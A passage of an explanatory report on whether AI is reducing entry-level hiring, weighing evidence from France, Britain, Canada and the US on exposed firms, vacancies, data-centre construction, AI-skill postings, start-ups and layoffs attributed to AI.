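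Only 31% of the firms that used AI had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed. For 38% of firms, a lack of uses for AI was the main reason they didn't use it more. Firms that haven't yet become more productive with AI have little reason to hire fewer beginners, unless they expect gains later.

This makes the comparison of firms weak evidence for or against an effect of AI on employment. A firm that reports intensive use may have started only recently, and a difference in its total employment would take time to appear. The published comparison also covers staff of all ages, whereas the Danish study of workplaces looked at early-career staff separately and still found no difference.

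INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has weakened over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added has been rising. Value added is what an industry produces minus what it buys from others. It falls along with employment in an ordinary slump, so a lack of customers does not explain the job losses well. AI could explain them, since it lets fewer programmers produce more, but firms could also be shedding people they overhired and never fully used. INSEE expects the adjustment to affect young people entering the labour market.

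DG Trésor, the economics department of the French Treasury, concluded in a June 2026 paper that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest. The first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT.

### Exposed firms in Britain

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used a difference-in-differences analysis of 2021 to 2025 to compare British firms and occupations that were more and less exposed to language models. Highly exposed firms reduced employment, with the cuts concentrated in junior positions.

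Klein Teeselink studies employment in both occupations and firms, as Singh (2026) describes in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Studying both is useful because if a bank replaces ten junior analysts with ten client advisers, employment falls in an exposed occupation but not at the bank. A fall in total employment at exposed firms suggests that they did not create enough other jobs to replace the lost junior ones.

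Unlike the studies of adopters, this design classes a firm by the work its staff do, whether or not it uses AI. This avoids the bias from firms choosing whether to adopt AI, because a firm's mix of occupations years before ChatGPT can't have been a response to it. But exposed firms are mostly in business services, finance and technology, so interest rates and the end of the hiring boom remain possible causes. Remote work is another, although Britain was the only country where Lambert and Schindler's AI estimate stayed significant after they accounted for it.

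Klein Teeselink found effects in high-wage parts of the labour market and suggests that language models may therefore reduce wage inequality. Lower inequality would not necessarily help beginners. If a graduate who would have earned £45,000 at a consultancy takes a job at £28,000 instead, pay becomes more equal without anyone being better off.

### British vacancies

Online job postings in Britain fell 31% between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2025, according to a McKinsey analysis reported by Carrier Management (2025). Postings for jobs that AI is likely to change significantly, such as those in technology and finance, fell 38%. That was almost twice the fall in postings for other jobs, which implies that those fell roughly 20%. According to the article, slow growth, high borrowing costs and employers' cost-cutting also reduced postings. Here too, the baseline may exaggerate the decline,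 since American postings for exposed occupations peaked in the same months of 2022.

*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) gives a smaller estimate, using an exposure index built from the tasks that British workers do. In the second quarter of 2025, postings were 5.5% lower than if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT's release had continued. The two figures measure different things, but they can be roughly combined. If postings fell from 100 to 69, a 5.5% shortfall means they would have fallen to about 73 without the change in hiring patterns. Only about 4 of the 31 points would then be linked to AI exposure, and even those could partly reflect something else that affected the same jobs.

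The same research found that nearly all British jobs had some exposure to AI by 2023–24, though only a minority were heavily affected. The extra pay associated with exposed tasks was about 12% lower than in 2017. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, so the pay figures alone are weak evidence of language models' effects.

### The cost of employing beginners

Employment also became more expensive in Britain. In April 2025, the government raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15%, and lowered the annual salary above which they pay it from £9,100 to £5,000. For most employees aged 21 or over, the tax is:

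tax = rate × (salary − threshold)

The employer's National Insurance contribution on a £25,000 salary rose from £2,194 to £3,000, which added 3.0% to the total cost of the employee. On a £60,000 salary, it rose from £7,024 to £8,250, which added 1.8%. The change therefore made beginners more expensive relative to experienced staff.

This could have contributed to the fall in junior employment at exposed firms, but only towards the end of Klein Teeselink's study period. It poorly explains the gap between exposed and other occupations, because the increase was proportionally largest for low-paid work, much of which has little exposure to AI. On its own, it should have reduced hiring more in shops and restaurants than in finance.

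Offshoring is a more serious alternative explanation for office jobs. Oliver Nash of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, warned against dramatic headlines about AI and graduate jobs and cited offshoring, economic uncertainty and a post-pandemic fall in recruitment as other factors, according to the institute. Work that people can do on a computer from written instructions is easy to give to a language model and also easy to send abroad. If a British accounting firm moved its routine bookkeeping to another country and kept its experienced staff at home, it would show the same fall in junior employment that researchers expect from AI.

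In a Morgan Stanley survey reported by Carrier Management (2026), British companies said that AI had led to net job losses of 8% over the previous 12 months, the highest figure among five countries and twice the international average. The survey covered only firms in five AI-exposed industries that had used AI for at least a year, so its results can't be applied to British employers in general. They are also hard to reconcile with the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which most firms reported no effect on employment.

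### Youth hiring in Canada

Canada provides the clearest case of a broad decline in youth hiring. A Statistics Canada study of November 2026, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* and Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

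The second finding matters because hiring in those jobs shows what would probably have happened without AI. Whatever reduced youth hiring there probably affected exposed jobs too, so only an additional fall in exposed jobs could be evidence of an effect from AI. In France, by contrast, hiring fell almost four times as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

If AI leaves graduates unable to find office work, they may apply to shops and cafés, which makes it harder for other young people to get those jobs. This competition doesn't explain a fall in total youth hiring there, because a café that hires a graduate instead of a school leaver has still hired a young person. AI could still have reduced hiring in a few occupations, such as programming, without producing a difference between exposed jobs as a whole and other jobs.

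In an earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) separated jobs that AI might replace from those where it is more likely to help. They considered both an occupation's exposure to AI and its complementarity with AI, meaning how far the work still needs a person alongside the technology. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure or complementarity. Some of the trends they found began before AI was widely available. They could not tell whether the more recent ones came from AI, the adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States.

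*AI on the Horizon*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49, cites Statistics Canada figures in which almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. Signal49's own research had found that employers were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI. Both can be true if firms shift a few posts from beginners to experienced people and keep their total staff the same.

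The Bank of Canada found a larger difference between occupations. The estimated risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 for workers highly exposed to AI, mainly because they have become less likely to find a job than workers with low exposure. Both groups still lost or left jobs at about the same rate. This resembles Kaymak's American results and is some evidence against a purely general slump. However, the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so part of the change may be due to the pandemic, when many AI-exposed workers were unusually secure.

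### Population growth and youth unemployment

Youth unemployment in Canada averaged about 13.8% in 2025, according to Business Data Lab (2026), the research arm of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. That was close to its 35-year average, but it had risen substantially from its post-pandemic low without a recession. Unemployment among people of prime working age rose much less. AI and population growth are two possible reasons for this unusual rise.

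After the pandemic, Canada admitted large numbers of international students and temporary workers, many of them young. When more people look for work, unemployment can rise even while employment grows. Suppose 900 of 1,000 young people in the labour force have jobs, so 10% are unemployed. If the labour force grows 8% to 1,080 and the number with jobs grows 4% to 936, unemployment rises to 13.3%. This would explain why some young Canadians can't find work even though Mehdi and Frenette found that employment grew.

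Population growth can also distort comparisons between jobs with high and low exposure to AI. If most newcomers took jobs in restaurants, shops and warehouses, where exposure is low, employment there would have grown faster than in highly exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. The distortion reverses when newcomers leave, because those employers then have fewer young people to hire. Some of the fall in youth hiring in low-exposure jobs could come from this smaller supply, making it a less reliable guide to what would have happened in exposed jobs without AI.

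Indeed Hiring Lab expects Canada's population growth to slow further in 2026, depending on how many non-permanent residents leave. It also reports that the share of Canadians in their twenties who work in well-paid, highly exposed occupations has slipped since 2022. If fewer young people are competing for work, youth unemployment could fall even as that share keeps falling.

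## Jobs created by the growth of AI

The growth of AI has created jobs, but few are open to graduates looking for a first office job. The largest measurable gain is in building data centres, where much of the work needs no degree and ends when the building is finished. Job postings that ask for AI skills have multiplied, but about 9% are entry-level, according to the only direct count. AI start-ups employ fewer people than other start-ups, and a smaller share of their staff are beginners.

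### Investment and construction

Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP.

Hardware spending creates fewer American jobs than its size suggests, because much of it pays for chips made in Asia. Data-centre construction, however, has to happen on site. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction involved in data centres has grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than if it had followed the broader construction trend. Its June 2026 estimate was 212,000. In November, when total American payrolls fell by 6,000, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

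Most of this work is temporary. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by the technology industry, that the data-centre boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but fewer than 700,000 permanent ones. A finished data centre needs only some technicians, engineers, and security and maintenance staff.

Construction hires beginners, but mostly those without degrees. EPI reports that 21.5% of people aged 22 to 27 without a degree work in farming, construction, installation or production, compared with 4.3% of graduates of the same age. Goldman does not break down its estimate by age. If workers aged 22 to 25 held the same share of the additional jobs as they did of ADP's panel in 2022 (7.4%), they would hold about 24,000 of them.

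Construction hiring also adds young workers to occupations with little AI exposure. This widens the gap between young workers' employment in more exposed occupations and what it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The effect is probably small, because the roughly 24,000 jobs are spread across the country.

### Postings that ask for AI skills

Estimates of the share of American job postings that involve AI range from under 3% to almost 20%, mainly because their definitions of an AI posting differ. Lightcast counts a posting if it lists at least one AI-related skill. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), these skills range from machine learning to AI ethics, and Lightcast updates the list every year. Both Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* and PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*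 (2026) use Lightcast's data. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026) instead counts any posting that mentions AI.

HRTech Edge reports the highest estimate for all postings, which comes from FrogHire.ai, a company that sells job-search tools. Two other sources cover only entry-level jobs. Particle.news' *AI Mentions Soar in Entry-Level Postings as Students Rethink Majors* gives figures from Handshake, a recruitment site for students, and College Help Guide describes a survey of 185 employers by the National Association of Colleges and Employers.

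| Source | What it counts | Period | All postings | Entry-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Postings that list an AI skill | 2025 | 2.6% | |
| PwC | Postings that require AI skills | 2025 | 2.8% | |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Any mention of AI | April 2026 | 5.4% | |
| HRTech Edge (FrogHire.ai) | Mentions of AI-related skills | Early 2026 | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| Particle.news (Handshake) | Any mention of AI | Class of 2026 | | 4.2% of full-time jobs, 10.3% of internships |
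| College Help Guide (employer survey) | Jobs that require AI skills, according to employers | February–March 2026 | | More than a third |

PwC found that US job postings requiring AI skills rose by about 472,000, or 66%, in 2025, to more than 1 million. In Australia, job advertisements that mention AI skills rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all job advertisements fell 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

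A posting that asks for AI skills may be for an existing kind of job. If a company has always employed a marketing assistant and now asks applicants to know ChatGPT, the count of AI postings rises by one but the number of jobs stays the same. Some postings mention AI without requiring any skill in it. Indeed Hiring Lab examined postings from July 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned AI and found that 52% involved building or using it. About a quarter gave no clear context, and 14% mentioned it only because the employer used AI to recruit. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruitment.

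*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a stricter method, in which experts read the job titles and duties in 1,023 postings to separate roles that build AI from those that only use it. They classed 230 of the postings as roles that build AI.

Pay offers some evidence that employers want AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) reports that the share of American vacancies requiring these skills rose from about 1% when OpenAI released ChatGPT to nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025. The extra pay for such vacancies also rose, after accounting for industry, education and required experience. Employers would have had little reason to pay more if they had only been adding fashionable words to their advertisements.

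FrogHire.ai's *AI Readiness in the Early-Career Labor Market* (2026) has the only direct count of how many of these postings are entry-level. It found 2.62 million postings between January 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, of which 233,035 (about 9%) were entry-level. If the same share applied to PwC's 472,000 additional postings, about 42,000 would be entry-level, and some of those would be existing jobs with a new requirement.

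That 9% partly reflects a narrow definition of "entry-level". FrogHire.ai's figures imply that only about one in ten of its postings is entry-level, while Indeed classes 46% of its postings that way. Comparing entry-level postings with others in the same database is therefore more informative. In early 2025, entry-level postings were 11% less likely than postings in general to mention AI skills. A year later they were 28% less likely, because AI requirements had spread faster among jobs for experienced people.

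Software development, where many AI specialists work, has few openings for beginners. In the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab classed 69.3% of software postings as senior. Fortune reports that the share of technology postings asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42% between mid-2022 and mid-2025. Even junior roles may have become harder to get. PwC's analysis, as described by Fortune (2026), found that entry-level postings in exposed occupations increasingly ask for skills once expected of senior staff.

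LinkedIn's data are more encouraging. "AI engineer" has been the site's fastest-growing job title among young American workers for two years in a row, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. But a title can grow fastest because very few people held it to begin with. LinkedIn counted 75,000 American postings for AI engineers at all levels of experience from 2023 to 2025, an average of 25,000 a year.

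LinkedIn reported 1.3 million new AI roles and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs worldwide, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The 1.3 million may include people whose work hardly changed, such as data scientists whose employers now call them AI engineers. More advertisements for AI specialists also do not necessarily help young people in general, and the St. Louis Fed found that they were associated with higher youth unemployment.

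### New companies

New companies create many jobs, so they could replace some of the junior roles that established firms no longer fill. AI makes starting a company cheaper, but it also lets a company operate with fewer people.

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI with others in the same industry that were founded at about the same time. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller, and the share of entry-level workers on their staff was about 15% lower, so they had about 36% fewer entry-level workers per company (1 − 0.75 × 0.85). For example, if a start-up had 20 employees, eight of them entry-level, a similar AI start-up would have 15 employees, about five of them entry-level.

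At those rates, it would take 57% more start-ups to employ the same number of beginners. The 25% difference in size comes from nearly 2,900 companies backed by Y Combinator, a prominent investor in start-ups, and may be smaller elsewhere. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that among tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies, AI start-ups were only 12% smaller. Neither comparison shows that AI caused the difference, since people who start AI companies may prefer small, experienced teams anyway.

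*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded before ChatGPT's release, with an average of 11 employees. It estimates that employment fell 7.5% at start-ups where AI could do all the work, compared with those where it could do none. At typical levels of exposure, the fall was 2% to 3%, or about a third of a job per company. The cuts mainly affected junior staff and people who did routine work.

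These start-ups shrank because more people left, while hiring hardly changed, which is the opposite of what most studies of larger firms found. Many of those who left spent at least six months out of work or took lower-paid jobs, which suggests they didn't choose to go. Employment fell much more at companies whose founders had computer science degrees (19%) than at others (3% to 5%), as one would expect if AI was responsible. But employment started to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, before OpenAI let companies build the model into their own software, so something else may have contributed to the early decline.

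Gupta and colleagues also found about 6% more new start-ups in the markets most exposed to AI. Jobs at these new companies nearly made up for the losses at existing start-ups, and total start-up employment fell by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The share of managers rose by half a percentage point, so the new jobs did not fully replace the junior ones that were lost.

Government records suggest a larger gain. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that the number of new firms rose by 20% more in industries highly exposed to AI than in others. The new firms in exposed industries were nearly 25% smaller, but there were enough of them to raise employment at firms less than two years old by 7.4%. Firms this young are a small part of the economy. If they held 3% of an industry's jobs, the increase would raise the industry's employment by only about 0.2%.

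Bena and colleagues' results do not show how many of the new jobs went to young workers. The share of software developers among start-up employees rose from 6.6% to 11.3%, so some young programmers may have found work there. ADP's fixed panel would miss these jobs.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Subtracting these from the 319,000 construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the two figures measure different things.

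The 208,000 figure is a gross flow, which adds up people who lost their jobs over three and a half years without subtracting those who found new ones. If a company lays off 100 people a year for three years and each finds work within six months, the count reaches 300, although no more than 100 were ever out of work at once. The 208,000 figure also includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI.

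The 319,000 figure is the difference between the number of construction jobs and the number there would have been on an estimated trend, so a different trend would give a different figure. It also includes workers who moved from other construction projects. If 50,000 electricians leave house-building for data centres, employment in data-centre construction rises 50,000 above trend, but construction as a whole gains no jobs.

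Neither figure separates young workers from older ones, so even if both were exact counts of jobs, they would not show whether beginners had gained or lost.

The reasons companies give for layoffs are also a poor guide to AI's effect. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI adoption by American firms kept rising over the same period. The layoff count evidently depends heavily on a few large announcements and on the reasons companies choose to give.

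Some companies cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. In April, Fortune reported that Oracle was laying off workers while spending billions on data centres. An economist at Indeed told the magazine that companies may be spending less on labour because they are spending more on equipment, as in earlier periods of technological change. The same investment can therefore create construction jobs and lead to office layoffs.

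Goldman does not describe a general wave of layoffs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its economists, who wrote in August that AI's effects on hiring were visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, they saw effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. The bank expects the "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

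### When higher productivity raises employment

AI can also create jobs in the occupations where people use it. If each worker produces more, a firm can lower its prices, and customers may buy so much more that the firm needs additional staff. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much sales change when the price changes.

Suppose a design studio has 100 employees, and AI lets each of them produce 25% more. Each design now takes 20% less labour. If wages are the studio's only cost and it passes on the full saving, its prices fall by 20%. With a constant elasticity, employment changes as follows:

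jobs after ÷ jobs before = 1.25^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Designs sold (100 before) | Employees (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

Employment rises only if the elasticity is above 1. In practice it usually has to be higher, because firms have other costs and may keep some of the saving as profit. If the studio cuts its prices by only 10%, an elasticity of 2 raises sales to 123, and the studio needs 99 employees.

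A company can add jobs overall while employing fewer beginners. Suppose 30 of the studio's original 100 employees are juniors, and the studio grows to 125. If AI does much of the junior work and the junior share of staff falls from 30% to 20%, the studio will employ 25 juniors, five fewer than before.

Evidence from start-ups fits the case where demand grows too little to protect jobs. Gupta and colleagues measured output by code contributions, which they could track for a fifth of the companies they studied. At fully exposed start-ups, output rose 64% and output per employee rose 75%, which implies about 6% fewer employees (1.64 ÷ 1.75 = 0.94). Code is an imperfect measure of output because a company can write more of it without selling more.

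By contrast, Gupta and colleagues estimate that employment rose by about 19% at start-ups where the only work exposed to AI was secondary tasks, such as documentation. In ADP's records, complementary use of AI was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Firms that adopted Copilot also hired more entry-level software staff.

### Jobs that were never advertised

Lost entry-level jobs are harder to count than new AI jobs because many of them are positions that employers never advertised. Suppose an accounting firm usually recruits 20 graduates a year. It starts using AI, recruits 12, and advertises for two AI specialists. The statistics would include two new AI jobs, but the eight missing graduate jobs would not appear as layoffs because nobody lost a job. Total postings would fall, but the data would not show why.

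Some jobs created by AI aren't counted as such. An accounting firm might train one of its accountants to manage its AI system instead of advertising the role, or if AI lets the firm lower its fees, a client might open another shop and hire staff. But employers usually have to mention AI to attract AI specialists, and they don't have to tell anyone when they decide not to recruit. Most studies find that young workers lost ground through reduced hiring, so counts of layoffs and AI job postings are likely to make the balance of jobs gained and lost look better for them than it is.

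Estimating how many jobs are missing because of AI requires a model of how many people firms would have hired without it. Goldman built one for the whole economy and estimated in April 2026 that AI had eliminated 25,000 American jobs a month over the previous year, according to TechRepublic's *AI Is Slashing 16,000 Jobs a Month in the US*. Goldman also estimated that AI had added 9,000 jobs a month by making workers more productive, for a net loss of 16,000 a month. By comparison, layoffs that companies attributed to AI have averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023.

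By June, Goldman's estimate of the net job loss had fallen to 11,000 a month. The April model probably overstated the loss because it did not fully count hiring for data centres and power systems or the extra demand that lower prices create (Allwork.Space, 2026). However, most of the omitted construction jobs would not replace entry-level office work, so they would improve the national total more than a graduate's chances of finding a first job.
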